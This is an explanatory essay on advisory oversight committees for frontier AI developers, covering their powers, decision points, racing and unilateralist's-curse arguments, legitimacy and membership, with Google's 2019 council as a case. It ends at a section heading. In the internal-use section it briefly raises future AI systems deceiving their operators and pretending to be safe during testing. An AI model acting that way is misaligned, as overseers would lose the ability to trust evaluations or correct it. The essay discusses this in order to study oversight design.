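# Advisory oversight committees for the development of transformative AI

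## What an advisory committee is and which decisions it would oversee

An advisory oversight committee is a standing group of people from outside the team that builds an AI system. It reviews decisions about the system and advises the people who make them. The proposal is to attach such a committee to the few projects that might produce transformative AI, so that the builders are not the only people judging their work.

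Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition depends only on the size of the effect, not on how the system works, whether it resembles a human mind or whether the change is good. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, from the Global Priorities Institute, a research group at Oxford, uses the same comparison and infers that both the opportunities and the risks would be dramatic. A committee that blocks a safe system therefore does real damage too. Nobody can tell with confidence which model will be transformative, and a committee that waits for certainty will act too late. In practice it would have to start with frontier models, the most capable of their day, even though many of the systems it reviews will change rather little.

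The developer is the company or team that builds and trains the system. The owner is whoever has final authority over it in law and in practice, which may be the controlling shareholders, a chief executive, a board or a state. Sometimes developer and owner are the same few people. In a large company they usually are not, and the engineers may want six more months of testing while the owner wants to launch. Legal authority and practical control can also belong to different people, which makes the owner harder to identify. The committee needs to know who the owner is because its advice must reach someone who can act on it, and the developer's safety team cannot.

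Several other bodies do similar work. A company's board of directors sets strategy, is responsible for overseeing risk and can replace senior executives. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) explain in *How to design an AI ethics board* that many directors work part-time and rely on management for information, so they would benefit from an independent ally inside the company. Internal audit, the department that checks whether a company's controls work, can be that ally. An ethics board could add another layer of oversight, though it usually cannot force the directors to do anything.

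A regulator has legal power over every company in its field, whether or not the company consents. A committee normally exists because a company wrote it into a charter or signed a contract with it, and the company can often dissolve it. An auditor reports how well a company's conduct or claims match a standard, but this doesn't settle whether the company should go ahead. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access to its staff, models and records, and can establish what a model does. A committee considers questions such as whether that behavior is acceptable, given what the owner proposes to do with the model.

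Schuett and colleagues use the broader term "ethics board", by which they mean any "collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". A body could meet that description without ever seeing a plan for a training run.

### From consultation to appointing directors

Two committees with the same name can have very different powers. From weakest to strongest, the main ones are these:

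1. To be consulted. The owner has to ask the committee before deciding, and may then do as it likes.
2. To publish. The committee may tell the public what it advised, whether or not the owner is happy about it.
3. To delay. The committee may hold up a decision until the owner meets stated concerns.
4. To veto. The committee may forbid a decision outright.
5. To appoint or remove directors. The committee chooses some of the people who rule on the system.

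Only consultation and publication are strictly advisory, because they leave the whole decision with the owner, though publication can make advice embarrassing to ignore. A committee that can delay, forbid or appoint shares in running the company, even if it is called advisory. If a rival launches first, a six-month delay may hurt the owner nearly as much as a veto.

Most existing oversight bodies mix advisory and binding roles. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions, but they concern content on Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft's AI ethics committee, AETHER, advises the company's leadership. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee oversees its human rights policy and, as Schuett and colleagues report, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust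 elects directors, so both have powers beyond giving advice.

Even consultation depends on the owner choosing to consult the committee. For three years, Axon, which makes tasers, had an ethics board for policing technology. In 2022 the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without asking the board first, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned.

A committee that holds a stronger power does not automatically hold the weaker ones. A body that elects directors may have no right to see a model before launch, and one that can veto a launch may have to keep its reasons private. Power over one kind of decision also does not extend to other kinds. For example, a right to delay releases does not let a committee stop a training run from starting. A committee's powers therefore have to be assessed separately for each decision.

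### The decision points in building a frontier model

A decision point is a moment at which development can be allowed, delayed or stopped. A frontier model passes through at least five.

**The start of a large training run.** Training uses a great many chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to the data. Before it begins, the developer has chosen the model's size, the data and the training method. A committee could be asked whether the expected abilities include dangerous ones, which safeguards must be ready by the end of the run, and what result would make the developer stop. There is no model to test yet, so the committee would have to rely on shaky forecasts. Schuett and colleagues mention the concern that certain dangerous capabilities might emerge at some point as models grow. However, a refusal would cost the developer less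 at this stage than at any later one.

**Continuation.** During a training run, the developer saves copies of the model and can test them. The committee's task is now narrower and more technical. It considers whether the model has crossed a threshold that everyone agreed on beforehand and, if so, whether the run should pause. Pausing leaves chips idle, which costs money by the hour. A committee that meets four times a year can't help with this decision unless it has set the thresholds in advance and left someone on site with the authority to pause the run.

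**Internal use.** A developer's staff can use a model before any customer does. A committee could ask which people and automated processes may use it, what the model may access on the company's network, who monitors it, and whether it may write code for its own successor. Schuett and colleagues (2023) call deployment a decisive moment. That is plainly right for accidents and misuse among the public, but it fits less well where a model can act autonomously on the developer's own machines. They also raise the possibility that future systems will deceive their operators and only pretend to be safe during testing. If that happens, good test results are weak grounds for giving a model wide permissions inside the company, and a committee whose remit starts at release would be too late to review that decision.

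**Release.** The committee would have the most to review when a developer decides how to release a model, which is rarely a yes-or-no choice. The developer can offer the model through an interface on its own servers, where it can screen customers and cut off those who misuse it. It can publish the weights, which lets anyone run and alter the model. It can also stage the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, by putting out a smaller model first and larger ones only if no meaningful misuse turns up. Some people have criticized that approach. The committee could be asked which of these routes suits the model and whether the developer's safety case holds up. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Schuett and colleagues compare the committee to an institutional review board, which vets research on human subjects, but with its concern widened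 to safety in general. Such a board might review the risks itself, check other reviews for obvious gaps, or commission an outside review. They would also have it review research papers, since a published finding can help someone do harm even if the model isn't released.

An advisory committee would oversee decisions about withdrawing a model. A developer can switch off a model that it serves from its own machines, though customers who have built on it will object, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. Before release, while no revenue depends on the answer, the committee should ask the developer what evidence would lead it to withdraw the model.

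Some of the most important choices aren't made at any of these points. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could also advise the directors on research priorities, commercial strategy, partnerships, and fundraising or mergers. New investors who care more about profit can gradually pull a company away from safety, which is known as mission drift. They also note that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would take. Such a shift affects every later launch, but a committee that reviews models one at a time could easily never discuss it. This is a reason to let the committee see strategy as well as models, though an owner will be less willing to grant that access.

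### Where the idea came from

People who wrote about artificial general intelligence (machines that match or surpass human intelligence across the board) in the early 2000s worried a good deal about control, and they tended to look for it in the machine itself. Goertzel (2002), an AI researcher who was building his own system, asked which values would survive if a machine repeatedly rewrote its own code. He proposed building in abstract values and teaching more concrete ones through experience. The system's engineers and teachers would do this work, and the essay does not propose a committee to supervise them.

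On another list that June, Eugen Leitl told Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was working on a theory of "Friendly AI", that any self-improving system he built would be his and nobody else's. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, replied that this was part of the problem to be solved, and that the end result could be the same as if any other competent group had made the system. It is very uncertain whether a design could achieve that, but if one did, it would matter much less who the builders were, and outsiders would have less to supervise.

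A year later, Hibbard's *SIAI critique*, posted to SL4 and a sister list, criticised the safety guidelines of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked. It began by charging that the institute had failed to recognise the importance of the political process in creating safe AI, a charge Yudkowsky (2003) quoted and answered in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Hibbard wanted public regulation of the powerful, which is outside oversight by a regulator rather than by an advisory committee.

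In 2008, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, commissioned something closer to a committee, a panel on long-term AI futures chaired by Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. Nineteen of its 25 members met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Its three focus groups covered the pace of progress, concerns, control and guidelines; the nature and timing of disruptive advances; and ethical and legal challenges. The panel's brief included the possible loss of human control over computer-based intelligences, and whether it was worth drawing up research guidelines or policies to constrain autonomous systems.

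This committee of experts took the subject seriously well before most of the field did, but it lacked most of what an oversight committee needs. It had no owner to advise and no particular system to review, and its members came from the profession whose work they were assessing. It was also a study that ended with a report, whereas an oversight committee has to keep reviewing decisions as they arise.

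In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up whose stated aim was to build general intelligence. According to press reports, a condition of the sale was that Google would set up an ethics board to oversee the use of the technology. The companies did not publish a list of the board's members, so outsiders had little chance to judge whether it did anything. If the reports are right, the sale shows one way such a committee can be created. The founders could ask for it because they had something Google wanted. Founders have the most leverage of this kind just before they sign, and much less afterwards.

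### Five design questions

Later boards had a rough time in public. Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, met strong resistance to some of the people on it, and shut it down a week later. With that failure and Axon's in view, Schuett and colleagues produced the first systematic treatment of how to build such a board. Earlier work on design, of which they single out a white paper by the consultancy Accenture, had covered only a handful of considerations and had not asked how each choice affects the risk from AI. They put five questions:

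1. What are the board's responsibilities, meaning its purpose, its rights and its duties?
2. Which legal form does it take, inside the company or outside it?
3. Who are its members?
4. How does it reach a decision, and does that decision bind the company?
5. Which resources does the work require?

The paper dates from 2023 and is partly out of date. For example, it lists OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as medium-sized research labs. It offers companies a set of options, with little evidence yet on which of them work, and deals with harm to large groups of people from accidents and misuse. Its questions are still relevant, and with small changes they also apply where the owner is a state.

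Schuett and colleagues consider four responsibilities beyond advising directors and reviewing releases. A board could support risk assessments, for instance by spotting hazards the company has missed or trying to get round a model's safety filter. They warn that other teams may do their own assessments less carefully if they expect the board to catch mistakes. A board could also review the company's risk management as a whole, which would add a lot if the company has no internal audit but rather little otherwise. It could interpret the company's published principles, which are vague by nature, and rule, for example, that releasing an easily misused model would breach a promise to be socially beneficial. This helps only if the company takes its principles seriously and doesn't just use them for public relations. Finally, the board could hear from whistleblowers, such as an engineer who has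 found a serious flaw and whose manager threatens dismissal. Schuett and colleagues find this role very promising but think it could easily make things worse, since it depends on employees knowing about the board and trusting it.

The listed questions are hard to answer separately. For example, reviewing risk management demands expertise that most members of an ethics board will not have, and more hours than a part-time body can give. A company that assigns the board this task has therefore largely decided who must sit on it and what it will cost. If the company then appoints eminent generalists for a few days a year, the board cannot carry out this duty, and other people in the company may be relying on it to do so.

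## Should outside experts judge instead of the developers?

All five questions assume that outsiders should judge, which isn't obvious. The developers of a frontier model know more about it than any outside expert, and most of them want to avoid causing a disaster. One argument for outside judges concerns developers' incentives, another concerns what happens when several developers each decide independently, and a third concerns the rights of people who never agreed to the risk. An objection can defeat one of these arguments without defeating the others, and they don't all support the same kind of committee.

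### Who bears the loss

Suppose an owner can release a model now, or wait until the developer has removed the danger. Write *p* for the probability that releasing it now causes a disaster, *L* for the loss from that disaster, and *D* for the cost of the delay, including whatever users would have gained in the meantime. Releasing now costs *pL* on average and waiting costs *D*. Someone who counts every cost, whoever pays it, will therefore wait when

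*p* > *D*/*L*.

Now take a developer that pays the cost of the delay but bears only a share *s* of the loss, because most of the victims would be strangers. To this developer a disaster costs *sL*, so waiting pays only when

*p* > *D*/(*sL*).

With *D* = 1 and *L* = 1,000, someone who counts the full loss stops when the risk reaches 0.1%. If *s* = 0.05, the developer stops at 2%. At a risk of 1%, society's expected loss is 10 from releasing the model and 1 from waiting, so waiting is clearly better for society. The developer's own expected loss from a release is 0.5, so it releases the model even though nobody has lied or misjudged the odds.

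The numbers are invented, but the example shows when an outside judge would matter. If everyone puts the risk at 5%, the developer stops without any committee, and if everyone puts it at 0.05%, releasing is right by either threshold. The conflict of interest changes the decision only when the risk falls between the two thresholds. Both thresholds assume that waiting removes all the danger. If a delay removes only half of it, they double to 0.2% and 4%, and a delay that removes none of it is never worthwhile. A committee that asks for six more months should therefore be able to explain how the developer would use them to reduce the danger.

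In practice, a developer doesn't bear the whole burden of a delay either. Patients who would have had a new drug sooner bear some of it. If the developer bore 5% of that burden and 5% of the loss, its threshold would fall back to exactly 0.1%. The problem is that the developer bears the lost revenue while most of the harm falls on others.

Developers have a strong reason to guard against human extinction because they would die too. They have much less personal reason to guard against lesser disasters. If a model helps a criminal gang shut down hospitals in another country, the developer may face lawsuits and a bad year, but its staff will be unharmed. Even with extinction, an engineer might accept a 1% chance of dying in exchange for enormous wealth or a cure for ageing. The engineer has no right to take that gamble with everyone else's lives, even if people may take it with their own.

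Models of AI races disagree about how far a shared danger restrains anyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) gives governments a choice between pausing completely and racing at a 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. The result depends on how much the winner gains and how bad an uncontrolled system would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, because a catastrophe that hits winner and loser alike cancels out when each racer compares its options. Suppose a rival will run the same risk whatever the developer does. The developer then faces an expected loss of *pL* if it goes ahead and *pL* + *D* if it waits, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *L* is the loss from it, and *D* is the added loss from falling behind. It has no selfish reason to wait, even if it bears the whole loss from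 a catastrophe. The fear of dying restrains a developer only to the extent that it believes its own restraint will make the world safer.

Outsiders have interests as well. People will blame a committee member for a disaster that the committee let through, but few will blame anyone for a useful model that arrived a year late. Suppose releasing a model is better for everyone overall if its risk of disaster is below 0.1%. A member who feels the whole loss from a disaster but only a tenth of the harm from delay would accept a risk of only 0.01%, and so would block a model with a risk of 0.05%. Other members may be too willing to approve a release, such as an academic whose laboratory relies on the company for computing power. The developers' conflict of interest is therefore a good reason not to let them decide alone, but not a reason to trust any particular outsider. An owner who accepts this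 argument would have to look for people whose interests differ from the company's and from one another's.

### Several developers deciding separately

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that would remain even if every developer cared only about the common good, which would remove the conflict of interest. When any one of several agents can take a step that affects everybody, the agent with the most optimistic estimate decides for all of them. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying they could do little harm, and their descendants devastated large areas of farmland.

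In their model, each of *N* agents forms an estimate of a project's value, which equals the true value plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Let *p* now be the probability that one agent wrongly approves a harmful project. All *N* agents hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Harmful projects go ahead too often even when no agent is selfish and the agents' errors in estimating a project's value are unbiased. If the true value is one standard deviation of error below zero, a single agent approves the project about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one approves it is about half.

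In this example, five developers each wrongly judge a harmful system to be safe 10% of the time. The table gives the chance that at least one of them goes ahead, assuming that a committee lowers the error rate to 2% and that the developer follows its judgement.

| Arrangement | Chance that a harmful system goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Five developers, no committee | 41% |
| A committee at one developer | 36% |
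| A committee that never errs, at one developer | 34% |
| A separate committee at each of the five | about 10% |
| One committee deciding for all five | 2% |

A very good committee at one company hardly helps, because four other companies can still make the mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the same reasoning to competition between states, where the least cautious may determine the outcome. Regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country, but this is harder across borders. The unilateralist's curse therefore supports oversight of the whole field but gives little support to a committee at any single developer.

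The calculation also assumes the errors are independent. If all five developers run the same flawed safety test, they will tend to be wrong together, and the 41% figure is too high. For the same reason, separate committees that read the same evaluations would reduce the risk by less than the 10% figure suggests. A single committee for all five does best in the table because the system faces one judgement instead of five, but when that committee is wrong, it lets the harmful system through at all five developers. A single committee would also require five rivals to agree to obey it.

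A developer could correct for the unilateralist's curse without outside help. Sensible bidders at an auction bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner has probably overestimated it. A developer could likewise ask what it would mean if every competent rival had looked at the same system and held it back. In one worked case, Bostrom and colleagues find that an agent should go ahead only if its estimate of the value exceeds zero by 0.54 standard deviations of error when there are two agents, and by 1 when there are four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that agents who allow for their own fallibility will act cautiously anyway, so people are wrong to think the curse affects any group of agents.

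This works in theory, but the agents need to know roughly how many others there are, how large everyone's errors tend to be, and that the others are making the same correction. Bostrom and colleagues concede that humans at best roughly approximate such reasoners. A company under commercial pressure has an extra motive to skip the correction. An owner could have a committee routinely ask whether any other developer has held back a similar system, and what that developer knew.

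Sharing information can also reduce the unilateralist's curse, though the evidence may itself be dangerous to spread, and people who have seen all of it may still disagree. A majority vote among those able to act would also help, because the outcome would then depend on the median estimate rather than the most optimistic one. Bostrom and colleagues do not propose giving each participant a veto, because the curse works in reverse when any one agent can block a good project. If each of five committee members could veto a release, and each independently rejected 10% of beneficial systems by mistake, the committee would block 41% of them. The United Nations Security Council has this problem, since any of its five permanent members can stop a resolution.

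A vote among developers would still leave out some people whose opinion matters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some agents cannot take a step today only because they judged it a bad idea years ago and never acquired the means. AI companies lose sceptics in much the same way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* mentions the safety researchers who resigned from leading laboratories in 2024, some from OpenAI's Superalignment team, because they were concerned that launch dates were taking precedence over safety. Those who stay are, on average, more comfortable with the risk. A committee can include people who left or never wanted to join. This seems a better reason to include outsiders than the one in the table, because it holds even if there is only one developer.

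#### Is the curse really a curse?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against a general rule of deference because progress has often depended on people who acted against the consensus, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who wanted doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a missile warning as a false alarm. People already face plenty of pressure to conform, and such a rule would add more. The essay accepts that some fields, such as weapons technology, need special care, but says that the harms there are well understood and that altruists acting alone are a minor factor. It argues that anyone who wants to stop a project should base their case on its specific harms.

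Bostrom and colleagues anticipate much of this. They consider Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and would presumably have lost a vote among everyone with access to them. They answer that a wider electorate might have backed him, and that history may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They also allow that the unilateralist's curse may have done good on balance in the past, by offsetting too much deference to authority. That concession means whether people should be reluctant to act alone depends on how cautious people in their field already are.

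Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a way to tell in which fields the curse does harm. He accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions usually contain the damage. A chemist who finds a promising malaria molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of drug development exist to catch the problem. Markets even benefit from entrepreneurs who overrate their ideas. The harm occurs where society has no such filter, and Armstrong gives as examples tail risks (unlikely but extremely bad outcomes), weakly regulated fields and new technologies. He places future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three categories.

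Gain-of-function research, which can make flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them, is one example of a tail risk. When critics challenged the work, the researchers relied on internal reviews, reviews by colleagues with closely aligned priorities and the general value of knowledge. These methods had worked well for ordinary research, but nobody had designed them for a possible pandemic. An AI committee made up of machine learning researchers could repeat the mistake even if it were entirely "external". The 2009 AAAI panel had the same weakness.

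A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* suggests thinking unilaterally and acting multilaterally, which seems about right. Committee members should form their own views and argue for them openly, and show restraint only in the decision itself. Another commenter notes that the theory assumes everyone is pursuing the common good. If developers have different goals, the formula no longer shows that they act too often by a shared standard. That weakens this argument for outsiders, but if the developers are selfish, their conflict of interest is another reason to have outsiders judge.

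### Whose consent counts

The argument from legitimacy starts from the principle that people who face a serious risk because of someone else's choice should have a say in that choice. A developer of transformative AI would expose millions of people to a danger they never agreed to and cannot avoid by refusing to buy the product. These people have no say when the developer decides alone, so it should not do so, even if it has excellent judgement and no financial stake.

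Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which any of three agents could launch a project that would affect millions of other people. Two of the three think the project is worth doing, but nearly all of the other people affected think it is a bad idea. A majority vote among the three would approve it. Asking everyone affected might seem morally better, but they leave the matter open, noting only that the people able to act are often easier to identify.

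Even if the developer should not decide alone, it does not follow that experts should judge. A professor of computer science, a retired general and a virologist do not represent the people at risk. Nobody voted for them, and if the company picked them, the decision has only moved to a slightly larger group that the public cannot remove. A committee could gain some legitimacy if a parliament appointed its members, if it had to publish its reasons, or if some of its members were ordinary citizens. Technical expertise does not change who appoints the committee or whom it answers to. The legitimacy argument supports an elected government more directly than an expert committee. By the same argument, people who want the model soon should also have a say, including those who are ill and waiting for treatments it might discover.

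A vote of everyone alive might not settle the matter either. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (written in 2017), Yudkowsky (2022) imagines a future in which nearly all thinking beings are human minds running as software, with no civil rights because people on Earth long ago decided, or voted, that such minds weren't real people. He regards an argument from democratic legitimacy as self-defeating if it leaves almost all thinking beings without a vote. The case is far-fetched for a committee reviewing next month's release, but it shows that a lasting decision about AI would affect more than the people able to vote today. It is unclear how any committee could speak for the others.

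### The case for leaving it to the developers

The engineers developing a model have worked with it for months and have seen strange behaviour that never made it into a report. A committee depends on what they choose to tell it. Outsiders should usually listen to them about how likely the model is to fail, and in what way, but engineers have no special standing to decide whether a given chance of failure is acceptable. The two questions are hard to separate in practice, because a committee member who cannot follow a risk estimate also cannot tell when it rests on a guess. But the engineers often don't make the decision anyway, and any argument that their knowledge should keep it away from a committee applies equally to a chief executive.

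A stronger point is that a committee takes time to read, meet and argue, and a careless rival may use that time to get ahead. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival will run the same risk if the developer waits. Waiting then removes only a tenth of the danger. With the earlier figures, the threshold for someone who counts all the harm rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the developer's rises from 2% to 20%. A committee that took the rival into account would reasonably approve some work it would otherwise stop.

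*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that whether one side races affects how likely the other is to race, through cooperation and deterrence. If waiting lowered the rival's probability of racing from 90% to 50%, the threshold for someone who counts every harm would drop back to 0.2%. The paper also argues that building AGI first wouldn't end the danger, because AI brings several independent risks, including the misuse of a system that works exactly as its makers intended, and some of them arise long after someone has built AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials may come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind looks worse. Much depends on how likely the rival is to race, and engineers are no better at estimating that than diplomats or economists, and quite possibly worse.

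Leaving everything to developers also means relying on them to stop in time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. In the happier one, developers pause on their own at the last minute to make their systems safe. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he called even this a "terrifying path" and said it was not one to aim for.

The hardest objection to answer is that a committee may not understand the danger. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, showed a draft about the company's plans for AGI to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). Altman wanted the governance of AGI to be widely and fairly shared. Soares replied that, in the short term, design by committee sounded like a bad way to avert the destruction of the world, and he later added that sharing governance widely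 so soon seemed reckless. He also told Altman that OpenAI looked likely to get everyone killed, and he opposed anyone launching an AGI alone because they had talked themselves into trusting it. Soares was criticizing something broader than an advisory committee, which reviews designs rather than producing them. But his worry still applies, because people with different half-understandings of a problem may settle on a compromise that none of them would defend.

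Yudkowsky's requirements for a good AGI project include secrecy about research, strong security and what he calls trustworthy command. For command to be adequate, everyone in it, including every member of the final governing board, must fully understand the difficulty and danger of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend). The technical leaders should even be able to keep a way to erase the disks ready, in case the board suddenly decides to publish the system. On this view, an outside committee that doesn't understand alignment adds another group that might do something disastrous. Each outsider with access could also leak the code, and Yudkowsky expects a leak to be fatal while builders can make a system powerful but not yet safe.

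An owner cannot easily fix this by choosing better members either. Yudkowsky cites the essayist Paul Graham's observation that people without good taste in design cannot tell which designers are good. Similarly, an owner who has never thought hard about how a system could fail cannot tell someone who understands the danger deeply from someone who only makes solemn statements about safety. Such an owner will probably appoint the second kind and be satisfied.

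But this fails as a defence of developers on Yudkowsky's own account. In 2017 he saw no adequate project, and he thought that the people building AI mostly lacked the necessary understanding too. He was willing to trust himself or Soares with the technical lead, and would not rule out Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. He admitted that he had no clear instructions for how anyone else could acquire what they had. An owner would therefore have a short list of names but no way to test whether someone else was qualified. Everyone else would also have to accept his judgement of who understands the problem, which is the sort of trust that outside review is supposed to make unnecessary.

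One of his requirements suggests a modest role for outsiders. He writes that an adequate project has put its assumptions about alignment into plain factual statements and checks whether they remain true. A committee member who could never have thought of those assumptions can still ask to see the list, ask who last checked each item, and notice when nobody can answer. This would catch a developer that had made no list or had stopped looking at it, but not a danger that the developer had failed to imagine.

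### A law, a board or open scrutiny

Severens (2021), in *Mauhn Releases AI Safety Documentation*, described an ethics board at Mauhn, a three-person company that hoped to build AGI. The board's members came from outside the company, the company's statutes set out the board's legal structure, and every founder, investor and employee had to sign an ethical commitment. A commenter replied that they would never want to put so much responsibility on anything called an "Ethics Board". Severens answered that someone has to take that responsibility, and that the alternatives are the company itself, which is clearly not the safest choice, or the government. Severens argued that legislation usually comes after the first serious incident and is too general for companies whose systems work in completely different ways, while a board can be designed for one company and still be free of conflicts of interest.

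Severens is right that a board can start work before a legislature does, and that it can deal with the details of one system. The two can be combined, though, since a law could require companies to have such boards and specify what the boards may see. A board designed for one company is also usually designed by that company. His claim about conflicts of interest is the weakest. ECGI's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* examines arrangements that move formal control to people committed to safety, and finds that they do little about the informal influence of investors, founders and large technology partners. Outside members who own no shares may still know that the company needs its next round of funding to survive. Severens gives a good reason for setting up a board early: investors are hard to persuade once a company is making a lot of money. Mauhn's own networks were still small and could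 only classify things, so its investors had given up very little by accepting the board at that point.

Open scrutiny is an alternative to all of these. William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, proposed in 2024 that nobody should impose a serious risk on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. He suggested that benefits might have to be ten times the costs, to allow for errors in the calculation. In the example with *D* = 1 and *L* = 1,000, that would lower the stopping point from 0.1% to 0.01%. Another participant in the discussion thought such a margin would cripple many developers, and Saunders withdrew the figure. Someone suggested in reply looking instead at how many people without a conflict of interest had thought carefully about the decision, how varied they were, and how much they agreed.

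The same commenter would be fairly happy to proceed if the developer had published its safety case, researchers around the world had studied it, and nearly all of them thought the project could go ahead under stated conditions. In the commenter's second case, the only technical experts who have studied the safety case are company employees and about ten advisers with security clearances, picked by the government. This second group is a fairly respectable advisory committee, but going ahead then would make the commenter wonder whether "we" were the villains.

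Kokotajlo takes a similar position in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He once thought the best protection against bad people seizing power through AGI was for good people to build it first. He now expects the situation to be chaotic enough to tempt even the good ones. He favours a compromise in which the public knows what the newest systems can do and can observe and criticise the people making the hard decisions. Scientists would be able to study the latest models and challenge the safety case, but the weights would be kept from terrorists.

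Open scrutiny draws on many more minds than a committee can, and an owner can choose ten advisers much more easily than it can control which of the world's machine learning researchers take part. Everyone can also see when serious people disagree, whereas a small committee may agree only because of who is on it. But one participant in the discussion of Saunders's proposal remarked that public debate is sometimes very insane. The discussion also includes a warning that an organisation that tries to answer to everybody may end up explaining itself only through its PR department. Some evidence is unsafe to publish, such as exactly how a model helped testers design a pathogen. Outside critics also have no duty to finish their review before launch.

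An owner can usually publish the methods, thresholds and general argument of a safety case, and should have to explain why if it keeps them secret. Dangerous test results, security arrangements and unreleased plans should go to a smaller group. An advisory committee would therefore have a narrower task than its supporters usually describe. It would examine what others cannot safely see and report publicly on whether the confidential evidence supports the published case.

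## Who sits on the committee and how it reaches a judgement

When a committee reports on evidence that nobody else may see, the public has to take its word. An owner who wants a favourable report can get one without overruling the committee, by appointing lenient members or writing rules under which members' doubts don't count.

### Appointment, terms and pay

The first members matter most because they often choose the later ones. A company's directors can appoint them, as Axon's did, or the company can set up a formation committee to look for them, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. Schuett and colleagues think a formation committee will often be better, since the job takes time and expertise. The company still picks the people who pick the members, so a formation committee puts only one step between the company and the oversight committee.

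A committee of Meta's board selects later members after checking their qualifications and background, and the public can suggest names. Anthropic's trustees also choose their successors. This stops an owner from gradually replacing awkward members with agreeable ones. However, a committee that starts with a narrow outlook can keep it for decades, so it would be sensible to let an outside body, such as a national academy of sciences, fill a few seats.

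Members of Meta's board serve three-year terms and can renew twice, for a maximum of nine years. If the owner has any say over renewal, a member in the third year of a term has a reason to avoid displeasing the owner. A single longer term would avoid this. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never because of a decision the member made. An owner who dislikes a decision can still look for a breach, so the other members should decide whether one occurred.

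Axon paid its committee members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. With two official meetings a year, that came to $15,000 plus travel. Members of Meta's board work part-time and reportedly earn six figures. A large salary gives a member more to lose, but an unpaid member can offer only spare time and probably has another employer to please. Control of the money matters more than the size of the salary. Meta's board has an annual budget of $20 million, which comes from a trust that Meta funds several years in advance. The company therefore can't easily punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the next year's budget, though it could still let the money run out.

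Most of the boards that Schuett and colleagues list have between 10 and 20 members. A larger board can take more cases and examine them in more detail, while a smaller one can discuss and agree more easily. A member with a conflict of interest also does more damage on a board of five than on a board of twenty.

### Google's council of 2019

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) failed over its membership before it could give any advice. Google had adopted AI principles in 2018, after what Time describes as an employee rebellion over a military contract. On 26 March 2019, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced the council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). It was to complement Google's internal procedures for applying the principles, meet four times a year and write reports on the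 company's AI projects.

ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* names the board's eight members: Joanna Bryson, Luciano Floridi, Bubacarr Bah, Alessandro Acquisti, De Kai, William Joseph Burns, Dyan Gibbens and Kay Coles James. Two of the appointments drew immediate objections. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s AI council faces blowback over a conservative member* explains that Gibbens ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and that thousands of Google employees had already protested against supplying the US Air Force with AI for drone imaging. James, who drew more anger, was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

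Acquisti, a privacy researcher, declined his seat within days. Fortune (2019) reported that on 1 April a group of Google employees published an open letter calling for James's removal because of her views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants. Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019) counted nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders among the signatories, while Time reported hundreds of employees. On 4 April Google closed the council, which had never met, according to AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google’s AI Ethics Panel* (2019). Google added a note to the top of its announcement from nine days earlier, saying that ATEAC could not function as intended "in the current environment".

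One lesson is to avoid controversial members, since they can put off other candidates and damage a board's credibility, as Schuett and colleagues warn. But a company that is too strict about this will end up with members its own staff find congenial, and such a board isn't independent either. The council's bigger weakness was that Google had chosen all eight members. An objection to James was therefore an objection to Google, which could end the dispute by dissolving the council. A separate appointing body could have defended or replaced her, and kept the other members in either case. It might not have prevented the protest, since employees objected to James herself and not to who had picked her.

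### Too few experts without ties

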